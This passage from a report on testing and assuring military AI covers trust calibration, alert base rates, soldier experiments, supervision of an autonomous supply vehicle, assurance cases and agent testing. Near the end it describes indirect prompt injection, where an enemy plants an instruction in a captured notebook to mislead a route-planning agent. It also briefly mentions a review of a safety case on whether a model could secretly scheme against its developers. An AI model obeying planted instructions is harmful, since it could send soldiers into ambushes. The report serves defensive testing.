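> Disuse = correct cues rejected ÷ correct cues seen

If a supervisor accepts 10 of 50 wrong reports and rejects 30 of 200 correct ones, her misuse is 20 percent and her disuse is 15 percent. Smith and colleagues treat zero on both measures as calibrated use. This standard is strict because an operator can meet it only if she has enough information to tell every correct report from every wrong one.

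### What an alert is worth

Suppose a target-recognition aid flags 95 percent of hostile objects and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. A patrol passes 10,000 objects, of which 1 in 100 is hostile. The aid flags 95 of the 100 hostile objects and 495 of the 9,900 others, so only 95 of its 590 alerts are right:

> P(hostile given an alert) = (0.95 × 0.01) ÷ (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 16%

The aid is "95 percent accurate" in that it classifies 9,500 of the 10,000 objects correctly. But a soldier who takes this to mean that 95 percent of alerts are right will expect about 30 false alerts and get 495. If he fires at every flagged object, he will attack about five harmless objects for each hostile one. He will also overestimate the risk from unflagged objects. He expects 1 in 20 to be hostile, but only 5 of the 9,410 are, or about 1 in 1,900.

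The value of an alert depends on how common hostile objects are, even though the aid's two error rates stay the same:

| Share of objects that are hostile | Alerts that are right | Unflagged objects that are hostile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 5% |
| 1 in 10 | 68% | 0.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 0.005% |

Test ranges often contain many targets because testers want plenty of data. If half the objects on a range are hostile, soldiers see 95 percent of alerts confirmed and learn to rely on them. They then continue to rely on alerts when they patrol a road where most alerts are false.

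A soldier can help by checking each flagged object himself. If he judges 90 percent of hostile objects and 90 percent of harmless ones correctly, and his errors are independent of the aid's, he confirms about 86 hostile objects and mistakes about 50 harmless ones for hostile. The share of correct identifications rises from 16 to 63 percent. The gain is smaller if the same dust or camouflage misleads both him and the aid.

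Many people stop checking alerts after hundreds of false ones. Smith and colleagues describe this "cry wolf" effect and cite a simulated drone task in which people followed alerts less promptly and less accurately when many were false. They also cite an experiment in which an aid's errors on easy targets reduced trust and reliance even though it handled difficult ones perfectly. Feedback may help, since *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* reports that earlier experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues eliminated disuse by continuously showing people how the aid's performance compared with their own. Such feedback is hard to provide in combat, because soldiers seldom find out which of the objects they ignored were hostile.

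### Comparing soldiers with and without the machine

A team test starts with a task that has a known right answer, such as finding dummy mines in sonar images. Soldiers do it with and without the aid, under the same time limit. Unaided soldiers should have their normal equipment and information, or the comparison will overstate the aid's benefit. Breaking Defense (2026) describes an Air Force experiment that compared AI tools with human planners. The scenario and data were unfamiliar to both, and everyone got the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the planners could use less of their experience than they would in a headquarters they knew.

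In a within-subject design, each soldier works both with and without the aid, so differences in ability between soldiers largely cancel out. Suppose testers want 80 percent power, at a 5 percent significance level, to detect an improvement of half a standard deviation. They need about 126 soldiers if separate groups work with and without the aid, but only about 20 if each soldier does both and the two scores have a correlation of 0.7.

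Soldiers also learn from the first session. Suppose practice adds six percentage points to accuracy and the aid adds two. If everyone starts without the aid, the aid appears to add eight points. Testers can correct this by having half the soldiers start with the aid, a technique called counterbalancing. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter et al., 2021) extended the comparison in a mine-detection task, where participants worked without an aid, with one that gave fewer false alarms and with one that gave more. Only half of them knew that the false-alarm rate had changed. Counterbalancing still fails if the aid teaches soldiers where mines usually lie, because those who used it first then do better without it.

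Response time matters as well as accuracy, since an aid can save seconds by encouraging soldiers to check less. Testers also measure workload, often with NASA's Task Load Index, on which operators rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) used a simple version with four air force image analysts. The analysts rated only the manual task, so their ratings are a baseline for later comparison with AI assistance but can't show whether AI reduces workload.

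The Institute for Defense Analyses developed a nine-item questionnaire to measure trust, the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), which covers how well users understand a system and how well they think it performs. Porter and Fealing (2022), in *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, explain that researchers previously had to infer trust by observing reliance. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?*, examined whether another popular questionnaire biases people's answers, and noted that trust may not perfectly predict reliance.

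Testers should therefore record what operators do as well as what they say. In *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, participants could accept a simulated system's reports of troop movements or review the evidence first. The system was right 67 percent of the time in one condition and 84 percent in the other, but participants were not told these figures. If their trust was well calibrated, they would be expected to review more reports from the less reliable system. The Department of Defense recommends in its AI guidebook that calibrated trust be tested early to avoid costly rework, but it acknowledges in its autonomy guidebook that its measures of human-autonomy teaming are not yet mature.

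### Experiments with military personnel

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education who had done the same tasks in 2022. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

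On the easier tasks, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of trials with AI advice, and civilians did so in 9.0 percent. These figures understate over-reliance because they include trials with correct advice. For trials with wrong advice, the fitted model gives 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians.

Military training may explain the difference, but the experiment can't establish that. Cadets also did better in practice, with 77 percent correct compared with 52 percent for civilians. The civilians' score was close to chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. However, the difference remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores. They also report that cadets failed to follow correct AI advice in 44 percent of trials, but this count appears to include cadets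 who had already given the correct answer, so it is poor evidence of aversion.

In one experiment, cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when they believed their adviser had been extensively tested, even though the "tested" adviser was no more likely to be right. In the field, deferring more to a tested adviser would be sensible only if the testing was good, so testers have reason to be careful about how they describe their results to soldiers.

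*Black Box Warfare* (2026), an Israeli study, used a replica of a real targeting aid. Schneier (2026) reproduces its abstract in *AI for Military Support* and reports that 2,015 military personnel took part across two experiments. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike based on information from human intelligence officers than from the AI, especially when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information eliminated this gap. The researchers found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study. The lower approval rate for AI advice is a mistake only if the AI is at least as reliable as the officers, and the extra approvals after more detailed information are an improvement only if those strikes were justified.

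Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 Australian officer cadets in 2024 for *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* Each cadet watched 12 clips and decided whether to shoot a stranger approaching friendly troops. Some clips had correct AI-style labels on people and objects, some had wrong ones and some had none. The labels made no statistically significant difference. They could have helped, since in one series cadets made far more wrong decisions when the stranger carried a camera instead of a rifle. But the cadets knew that labels could be wrong, and they could see the stranger for themselves.

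For the sharper clips in that series, the estimated effect of correct labels was zero compared with the average of the three label conditions. But the 95 percent interval runs from a one-third reduction in the odds of a correct decision to a 50 percent increase, so the result doesn't prove that labels have no effect.

Smith and colleagues studied fatigue in 41 active-duty personnel and analyzed data from 36 of them. Participants searched sonar images of the sea floor for threats in four sessions over about 24 hours without sleep. One session, in the morning or early evening, had no automatic cues, and the other three did. Cues did not improve detection when participants were alert. As participants tired, their accuracy with cues held steady, but they became worse at judging which of their own decisions were right, and they trusted the cues less. The decline in judgment matters because commanders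 use operators' confidence ratings to decide what to send to investigate or neutralize a threat.

The experiment can't show that cues protected tired operators, because nobody searched without cues when tired. The night and second-morning sessions also came last for everyone, so practice may have hidden some of the effect of fatigue. Each set of images contained only five objects of the main target type, so finding one more raised a participant's detection rate by 20 percentage points.

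These experiments give little support to the idea that soldiers approve whatever a machine recommends. But over-reliance can develop through long experience with a system that seldom errs, as it did among Patriot crews. The West Point cadets spent a median of 12 minutes on the survey, which is too short to reproduce that experience.

### Few soldiers and no real danger

Test teams can rarely get as many soldiers as they need. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports data from 114 soldiers at six US Army events, in groups of 6 to 26. One live-fire exercise ended when all three drones broke. In another, an armed four-legged robot malfunctioned, and only four of six soldiers completed a round of practice. The researchers developed a trust questionnaire for soldiers using weapons, but their analysis suggested it might not clearly measure trust.

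Having each soldier make more decisions only partly solves the problem, because one soldier's decisions resemble each other, as do runs in the same night session. Suppose ten soldiers each judge 20 alerts. If the correlation between decisions by the same soldier is 0.2, the 200 decisions provide about as much information as 42 independent ones. With the same correlation, a hundred soldiers judging two alerts each would provide about as much as 167.

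Researchers can keep volunteers awake for a day, but they can't ethically make them fear for their lives. Exercises with simulated ammunition add noise, confusion and an opponent. Fear might still change the results in either direction, since a frightened soldier could fire at every alert or stop looking at the screen. Testers therefore can't correct for it with a simple safety margin. They can increase workload, time pressure and sleep loss in steps, and treat a sharp drop in performance as a warning.

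### Whether a supervisor makes the system safe

A supervisor can prevent an accident only if she has the information, time, authority and skill to do so. Testers can measure each of these on the supply vehicle.

To measure whether the video gives supervisors enough information, testers show them recordings of moments when the detector missed a soldier and give them as long as they want to find him. If even experts find only 90 percent of the soldiers, the video doesn't show enough to find the rest, and faster reactions won't help. In Kahn and colleagues' harder tasks, the picture completely hid one identifying feature, so participants could not verify the advice.

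When a soldier first becomes visible at 25 meters, a supervisor has no more time to react than the detector does: about 1.5 seconds at 30 km/h or 8.1 seconds at 10 km/h. If the video and command links add half a second and she needs two seconds to recognize the danger and react, she will be too late at 30 km/h even if she never looks away.

At 10 km/h, she has time if she is watching. But if she supervises four vehicles, looking at each for five seconds in turn, and a soldier appears at a random moment, she has only a 43 percent chance of getting the two seconds she needs. She may do worse in practice. *Teammates Instead of Tools* cites a simulated surveillance mission in which the workload of operators controlling four vehicles exceeded an acceptable level most of the time.

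Supervisors have authority over the machine only if the stop command works and they have permission to use it. Testers can record how often supervisors wait for approval, and have a commander demand speed in half the runs to see whether supervisors intervene less. Testers measure skill by having supervisors do the task without the machine, then repeating the test after months of normal use. Dobos and colleagues describe a concern that people who leave difficult moral decisions to machines may lose the ability to make them. Repeated tests would show whether this happens.

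The probabilities of meeting these requirements multiply. Suppose the video shows the soldier clearly enough in 90 percent of cases, and the supervisor looks in time in 43 percent of those. She then recognizes him 90 percent of the time and orders a stop without delay 95 percent of the time. All four happen in 0.90 × 0.43 × 0.90 × 0.95, or 33 percent, of cases. If the vehicle alone would hit 1 soldier in 200, the supervisor reduces the rate to about 1 in 300, which is still more than three times the limit in the stopping claim.

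Testers can check this calculation by making the vehicle fail on purpose and counting successful interventions. But failures every ten minutes would keep supervisors unusually alert. Smith and colleagues cite evidence that people give up a search sooner when targets are rare. If testers instead arranged one failure per eight-hour shift, they would need 59 shifts without a miss, or 472 hours, to show with 95 percent confidence that supervisors catch at least 95 percent of failures.

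Supervisors can also introduce errors. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress. Tests of human supervision therefore have to include cases where the machine is right.

### A pass mark for human judgment

Under the US directive on autonomous weapons, designers must make sure that the people in charge of a weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to its use, but the directive sets no numerical standard. A program could define a pass mark for a particular task. For the target-recognition aid, operators might have to reject at least 95 percent of false alerts and accept at least 80 percent of correct ones, within the time available in combat. Both minimums are necessary because an operator who rejects every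 alert would meet the first.

This pass mark is too weak for the patrol described earlier. Operators could meet it while accepting 25 of the 495 false alerts and 76 of the 95 correct ones, so about one attack in four would hit something harmless. To keep that share below 1 in 100, operators would have to reject more than 99.8 percent of false alerts. To demonstrate this with 95 percent confidence, testers would need to present more than 1,900 independent false alerts and have operators accept none of them. Few test teams could get enough soldiers for that, so the developers would do better to reduce the number of false alerts or require confirmation from a different kind of sensor.

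Testers can't score some of an operator's judgments against a correct answer. For example, experienced commanders may disagree about whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, which depends on the target's military value. Testers can ask a panel of commanders to judge the same cases independently, then check whether operators' decisions fall within the panel's range. They can also change one relevant fact, such as the number of civilians nearby, and see whether operators notice and reconsider.

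The pace of decisions also affects test results. Shereshevsky contrasts a human-led process that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year with an AI system that could generate 50 in a day. An officer who reviews 50 targets in an eight-hour shift has less than ten minutes for each. If operators passed the test when they had half an hour per target, the result does not apply to an officer working at that pace.

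## Combining the evidence in an assurance case

The supply vehicle's team may have coverage figures, a designed experiment, thousands of trials, a proof about the runtime monitor and tests of supervisors. It still has to show that together they justify sending the vehicle out among soldiers. An assurance case is the written argument for this. It starts with a top claim and the context in which the claim should hold, then divides the claim into sub-claims small enough to support with evidence. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) applies the method to a simulated copy of British airspace and also recommends stating assumptions, so that outsiders can judge whether the argument holds.

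The argument for each step is easy to neglect. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that test evidence comes from one version of a system, under particular conditions, at sampled points and with particular measures. The team therefore has to explain why the results also apply to the fielded software and to real soldiers on the supply route. Without this explanation, claims and evidence only "create the appearance of assurance".

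A defeater is a doubt that, if true, would break a step in the argument. It may contradict the claim, as when the vehicle hits someone in an exercise. It may discredit the evidence, as it would if a technician found that the dummy's uniform had faded to a color no soldier wears. Or it may be a reason that sound evidence doesn't support the claim, such as the supply route running through scrub when the range is open ground.

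### A compact case for the supply vehicle

Suppose a unit wants to use the vehicle on one dry, level gravel route, by day and at no more than 10 km/h. The top claim is:

> On this route, the vehicle hits fewer than 1 in 500 soldiers who come into clear view in its path at least 25 meters ahead.

The claim applies separately to each of the eight combinations of dust, posture and clothing. The vehicle can hit a soldier by failing to stop, or by stopping and then driving on. If each happens in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters, their combined rate is below 1 in 500.

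| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loaded vehicle fails to stop in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters | Trials: 2,995 clean runs in each combination | The range resembles the route | Scrub beside the route hides the outline of a prone soldier |
| The trials included the conditions found on the route | Coverage: no pair of listed conditions in route recordings is missing from the trials | The list includes every condition that matters | Two soldiers carry a stretcher |
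| The vehicle also stops reliably when it returns empty | Experiment: no clear difference in stopping margin between loaded and empty vehicles | Load has no rare effects | An empty vehicle sits higher, and its camera misses some prone soldiers |
| The vehicle stays within the tested light and speed | Monitor: a proof of the cut-off rule, and range tests of its sensors | Crews leave the monitor on | A platoon short of ammunition overrides it at midnight |
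| After a stop, the vehicle drives into a soldier in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters (weakest link) | Operator: no wrong release of the brakes in 300 tests | A soldier rarely remains in the path when the supervisor decides | Soldiers under fire drop flat and stay there |

The last row is the weakest because its numbers depend on how soldiers behave in peacetime exercises. The 300 tests show with 95 percent confidence that the supervisors' error rate is below 1 percent, but that bound is ten times the limit in the sub-claim. The team closes the gap with exercise records, which show that a soldier was still in the path at the time of the supervisor's decision in only 1 stop in 20. Multiplying the 1 percent bound by this rate gives 0.01 × 0.05, or 1 in 2,000.

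Under fire, soldiers might stay in the path after half the stops. The same calculation then gives 1 in 200, so the top claim fails even if the vehicle always stops. If the team ran about 1,500 operator tests without an error, the result would return to 1 in 1,000. The team could also change the design so that the brakes release only when a radar confirms that the path is clear. By writing the case, the team learned that it should work on this problem next month, because another 10,000 stopping trials would not have helped.

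### How doubt accumulates

If a conclusion depends on three independent assumptions, each 95 percent likely to hold, the probability that all three hold is 0.95³, or about 86 percent. With ten such assumptions, it falls to about 60 percent.

Assumptions in a real case are seldom independent, since a rushed team may get several wrong at once. If each of three assumptions has a 95 percent chance of holding, the probability that all three hold is 95 percent if they always fail together and 85 percent if no two fail together. For ten assumptions, the range is 95 to 50 percent, so the relationship between assumptions matters more in a longer argument. These probabilities apply to the argument, not to the vehicle's safety. If an assumption is false, the vehicle may still be safe, but the case no longer shows that it is.

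Engineers disagree about whether to combine such numbers into one confidence figure for the whole case. Littlewood and Strigini wanted probabilities because a commander needs to know how much doubt remains. But the Department of Defense warns in its autonomy guidebook that overall confidence is hard to assess when the inputs include subjective judgments. The combined figure also depends on how finely the team divides its assumptions. A team might assign 95 percent to "the range resembles the route" as a single assumption. If it instead split that assumption into soil, vegetation, light, traffic and the behavior of soldiers, and assigned 95 percent to each, the product would be about 77 percent.

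The 95 percent from the stopping trials is a confidence level, not the probability that this vehicle meets the claim, so the team can't simply multiply it by a judgment about vegetation. A doubt nobody thought of also doesn't lower the combined figure. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that numerical confidence can create an illusion of rigor.

The main alternative is qualitative, meaning that a defeater either refutes its target or leaves it unchanged, as *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) explains. Subjective logic is a compromise that splits an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one. A tester who has seen a radar work 49 times and fail 49 times has 0.49 belief, 0.49 disbelief and 0.02 uncertainty. A colleague who knows nothing about the radar has an uncertainty of 1. Both might put the radar's chance of working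 at 50 percent if they had to give one number, but only the colleague would learn much from another ten tests.

For the supply vehicle, the sensible course is to report the measured failure rates with their limits, list the assumptions and unresolved doubts alongside them, and avoid combining everything into a single figure.

### American and British approaches

*Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kroll and Berzins, 2022) described assurance cases for AI as ad hoc. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), from the Pentagon's AI office and two research organizations, later proposed a common process. It gives every system the same top claim, that within its defined scope the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. The supply vehicle's claims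 about delivery and stopping would therefore belong to one case.

The framework also brings safety, security, legal and performance evidence into the assurance case. Kapusta and colleagues describe how separate reviews can miss a shared problem. For example, a cybersecurity team checks a robot's software for known weaknesses, and a safety board checks its mechanical reliability, but neither asks whether a misleading pattern in front of the camera could make the robot move dangerously.

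A system counts as "assured" only when the relevant stakeholders have enough confidence in the top claim and have accepted the case for it. But the framework doesn't set thresholds, methods or roles, so one program could require fewer than 1 collision in 500 encounters and another fewer than 1 in 50, and both would have followed the process. Kapusta and colleagues acknowledge that programs need more detail before they can apply the framework.

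The Institute for Defense Analyses' roadmap, by Porter and colleagues, is about getting better evidence. Its most distinctive demand is that testers obtain a model of what drives a system's decisions, then verify and validate that model before using it to predict behavior in untested situations. This would help justify using results from the test range to predict performance on the route. For example, if testers know that the detector recognizes soldiers by the outline of the helmet, they know it might miss soldiers when scrub or hoods hide that outline. However, nobody may be able to produce such a model for a large neural network.

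Porter and colleagues also want systems to have built-in data recording, so that exercises and missions provide evidence too. They ask testers to compare how quickly an enemy can find a new way to exploit the system with how quickly the force can counter it. An assurance case that assumes a fixed list of enemy exploits would omit this comparison.

British regulators have long required operators of hazardous equipment to argue for its safety in a safety case, which is an assurance case limited to safety. The nuclear regulator, ONR, gives its inspectors guidance on judging a safety case's claims, arguments and evidence. The Ministry of Defence's directive on military AI, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), requires teams to analyze the hazards that AI introduces and include its particular safety risks in the wider safety case.

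JSP 936 goes further than the American framework in making specific tests compulsory. A team must show that its system behaves safely when inputs fall outside the operating envelope, so the supply vehicle's team would have to show how the vehicle behaves on a wet road or at dusk. Like the Pentagon's Manual 5000.101, the directive requires separate data for independent verification.

The directive uses the term "assurance risk" for the danger that the assurance process itself falls short, for instance because requirements are too vague or a model is too complex to trace back to them. Where this risk is too great, the team must not use AI. But the directive also allows a team to argue that AI is no riskier than the person or equipment it replaces. A unit whose human drivers hit 1 soldier in 10,000 could not use that argument to justify a limit of 1 in 500 for AI. It would have to argue that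 keeping drivers out of ambushes is worth the added danger to soldiers on foot.

The cover note to JSP 936 describes it as an aiming point because many of the supporting tools are still in development. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* reports that Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow identified eight areas of difficulty in putting it into practice, including the adequacy of evidence and argument. The Defence AI Centre has since published a handbook for practitioners, which the law firm Burges Salmon describes as built around the life cycle of an AI system.

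According to the directive, machine-learning software often cannot be traced to a system's requirements at the most detailed level. The University of York's method, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), addresses that gap. It has six stages: defining the model's role in the system's safety, setting its safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage produces its own argument and evidence. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook lists AMLAS as one way to build an assurance case.

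For the supply vehicle, the team starts from the hazard that the detector fails to report a person. The vehicle needs about 2.4 meters to stop from 10 km/h, so the team might require the detector to report every soldier before the vehicle comes within 5 meters. The data must therefore include prone soldiers in ponchos between 5 and 25 meters away. The team then verifies the same requirement on images the developers have not used. None of the other three approaches requires such a continuous chain from a hazard to the training images. But AMLAS covers only the learned component, so the team still needs a separate argument for the brakes and the supervisor.

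### The Nimrod lost over Afghanistan

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Helmand province after refueling in the air. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave led the independent inquiry that produced *The Nimrod Review* (2009). His later account, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), attributes the fire to fuel that leaked onto a hot pipe. The crew could not reach that part of the fuselage, and it had no automatic fire suppression.

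The Nimrod had a recent safety case, drawn up by its manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence project team, with QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to the extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, as quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The case left 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified", according to Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. It had not properly dealt with the fatal hazard.

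Haddon-Cave found that the personnel and engineers at the Nimrod's home base had no part in preparing the safety case, and that very few of them knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation. The review concluded that a case prepared with proper skill and care would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

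The review traced these faults largely to a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. This inference is weak because the record came partly from years when the aircraft were younger and less heavily used. The fleet had since aged and flown heavily over Kosovo, Iraq and Afghanistan. The record also included fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, which should have counted as a defeater, but people had become used to them.

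Haddon-Cave criticized military safety cases in general for similar faults. Consultants with little practical knowledge of an aircraft wrote long documents about its original design and ignored its age. Auditors checked whether a team had followed the process but seldom whether its argument was right. In his December 2009 statement *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), he welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases.

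### Looking for reasons to doubt

A team that starts from the claim that a system is safe and then looks for supporting evidence will probably find some. Haddon-Cave called such cases self-fulfilling prophecies. He had the same worry about goal structuring notation, a way of drawing the argument as a tree with the safety claim at the top. He had seen diagrams yards long, whose complexity gave false comfort.

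Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases invaluable. The objection applies to any test report written to please a customer, and an assurance case at least sets out the steps of its argument so that critics can challenge them. This helps only if someone has the task, time and skill to do so. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", and he endorsed the view of two York specialists, John McDermid and Tim Kelly, that a case should argue that risks are under control and show where more work is needed. For the supply vehicle, such a case would begin with the risk to soldiers who drop flat under fire and present the 23,960 clean runs later.

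Having an independent reviewer does not guarantee a sound assurance case, since the Nimrod case had an independent adviser. Reviewers also need to form their own view before the developer's conclusions influence them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined an AI company's argument that its model could not secretly work against its developers. It recommends that reviewers identify the weakest parts of a case and judge the remaining risk before they read the developer's assessment. The company had itself listed defeaters and called them important, but maintained that its case would hold in the near future. The review argues that nobody can accept the remaining risk while defeaters lack mitigation.

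Reviewers may also disagree. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), which reports on workshops about certifying AI in machinery, found it hard to define objective criteria that would lead different auditors to the same verdict. It adds that auditors need expertise in both safety and data science. The need for both complicates Haddon-Cave's advice to write cases in-house, with a major role for front-line operators and maintainers. Soldiers know where people lie down beside a road, but perhaps only the company that trained the detector knows what was in the training images. A team that includes both should therefore write the case, and people outside the team should try to refute it.

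Those people can search explicitly for defeaters by taking each step of the argument in turn and asking what would make it fail. They then record each doubt, the reasoning behind it and its severity, as *Defeater Cards* proposes. The team can answer a defeater with new evidence, change the design or narrow the claim. If it can do none of these, the doubt stays in the case so that whoever accepts the remaining risk can consider it.

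An assurance case also has to change when the system or its use changes. Kapusta and colleagues require reassessment at regular intervals, after major changes and whenever a possible new risk appears. JSP 936 requires teams to monitor both performance and the operating environment, but CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* reports that this duty has not yet led to concrete terms. Language-model agents make the problem harder because, as *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues, they upset the assumptions that the system and the evidence are stable and that humans manage change.

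Monitoring the assumptions can reveal a problem before anyone is hurt. At the claimed limit of 1 in 500, the supply vehicle would have about a 55 percent chance of hitting at least one soldier in 400 encounters. A single collision would therefore not refute the top claim, and waiting for more would be indefensible. But suppose that in the first 100 stops on the route, the vehicle hits no one, but a soldier is still in the path at the supervisor's decision 12 times, where the case assumed about five. A count that high would have less than a 1 percent chance if the assumption were right. With a share of 12 percent, the last row of the case gives 0.01 × 0.12, or about 1 in 830, which no longer supports its sub-claim. The unit can then suspend the runs and repair the case.

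## Language models and agents in command and intelligence

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that produces new text in response to a request. An agent combines such a model with tools, such as database searches, and often with a memory, so that it can take many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. The unit that runs the supply vehicle might use an agent that reads patrol reports and drone logs every evening and proposes the next day's route. A bad route can send the vehicle into an ambush, and is harder to recognize than a failed stop because it may look as sensible as a good one.

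### What the Pentagon is buying

The Pentagon announced its Agent Network project in June 2026. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the project's agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. The Chief Digital and AI Office leads the project with the Pacific, Southern and European commands. MeriTalk lists the project's uses as operational planning, predictive targeting and decision-making workflows, under human supervision.

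Agent Network builds on work by Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra. Palantir's Maven Smart System, a digital map and mission-control platform, was in use in every combatant command by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The Pentagon also runs GenAI.mil, which gives the whole department access to commercial models. DIGITIMES Asia's *Pentagon deploys 100,000 AI agents, escalating algorithm warfare with China* (2026) reported that more than 100,000 agents had been deployed through it. That count doesn't measure how many agents influence combat, since an agent may only run a scheduled search, an example given in Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026).

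The department says that Agent Network does not select or strike targets autonomously. An agent that chooses which reports to read and which options to display still narrows the commander's decision, for example by showing only three of ten possible routes.

### The gap in the testing rules

Manual 5000.101, the Department of Defense's binding procedure for operational tests of military AI, does not cover language models or agents built on them. It excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. The department said it would update the manual once test procedures for these applications mature, but it had recorded no change by July 2026, a month after the announcement of Agent Network.

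The other guidance described earlier fills only part of this gap. Instruction 5000.98 requires trained operators and realistic conditions, but this doesn't settle how often testers should repeat a request or when a plan counts as wrong. The AI guidebook of February 2025 is not binding, and much of its advice concerns training data that a customer may never see. The Pentagon plans to revise its weapon testing policies, but GAO's related recommendation concerns testers' role in acquisition and the use of digital weapon models. For Agent Network, the department has promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" without naming a method or a pass mark.

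### Eight assumptions behind established tests

Better rules would need methods that work for agents. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, published in August 2026, Richard, Frase and colleagues asked what existing methods take for granted. They screened 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices. From these they derived eight assumptions, all of which agents weaken:

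| Assumption | Why agents weaken it |
|---|---|
| Testers can divide possible behavior into classes and sample each | Agents put together new sequences of actions as they work |
| Testers can specify the inputs in advance | Agents choose which sources to search |
| The set of connected tools and systems is fixed | Users can add tools and further agents after the test |
| Repeated trials are independent and come from one stable process | Small differences early in a run change all the later steps |
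| Evidence holds until someone declares a change | Memory alters behavior while the software version stays the same |
| The goal stays fixed | Agents reorder their priorities as the situation develops |
| Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Agents pass free text to one another, so nobody has specified how they interact |
| A person can supervise the system | Agents may act too fast, or too obscurely, for anyone to intervene in time |

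In one of the study's scenarios, an agent proposes moving a maintenance unit, and then proposes moving the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. Both proposals belong to the same class of behavior, reassigning a unit, so a tester who samples one case from each class might check only the harmless one.

How badly an agent violates these assumptions depends on its design. If it searches one fixed archive, keeps no memory between requests and works alone, testers can treat it much like other trained models. But that design would lack much of what the unit wanted, such as the ability to recall last week's ambush.

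### Sources that the agent chooses

Testers set the light and dust in the supply vehicle's experiments, but the route agent chooses which reports to open during a run. Suppose its routes are worse with radio jamming than without it. The jamming may have cut off the drone feed, leaving the agent to rely on week-old patrol reports. The effects of jamming and of the change in sources would then be confounded, as the effects of altitude and range were in the rocket tests.

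Testers can separate the two by recording everything the agent retrieved and supplying the same material in both conditions. This makes the comparison fair but no longer tests how the agent searches. The Air Force experiment described earlier gave AI tools and human planners the same briefing of about 20 pages, so it is also limited as evidence about agents that find their own information.

Retrieved text can also contain instructions. A language model receives both its instructions and its source material as text, so it may follow a sentence planted in a document as if it were an instruction. This attack is called indirect prompt injection. For example, an enemy who expects the unit to capture a notebook could write in it that route planners must treat the northern bridge as safe. Checking the file's type and format would not detect this sentence. Testers should plant similar sentences and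 count how often the agent follows them, though an enemy may write more effective ones.

### Runs that differ, and steps that depend on each other

An unchanged agent can produce different routes for the same request, so testers have to repeat each task with the same model version, settings, tools and starting memory. Suppose the old version proposes an acceptable route in 14 of 20 runs and the new version in 17 of 20. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise about 45 percent of the time. Published research has the same problem. Richard and colleagues cite a finding that seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents had reported effects smaller than the variation between runs.

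An average success rate can also hide a task that the system always fails, such as planning a night route, just as the supply vehicle's average failure rate could hide its worst combination of conditions.

Small error rates matter more when a task has many steps. If an agent gets each of 50 steps right 99 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, the probability that it gets them all right is:

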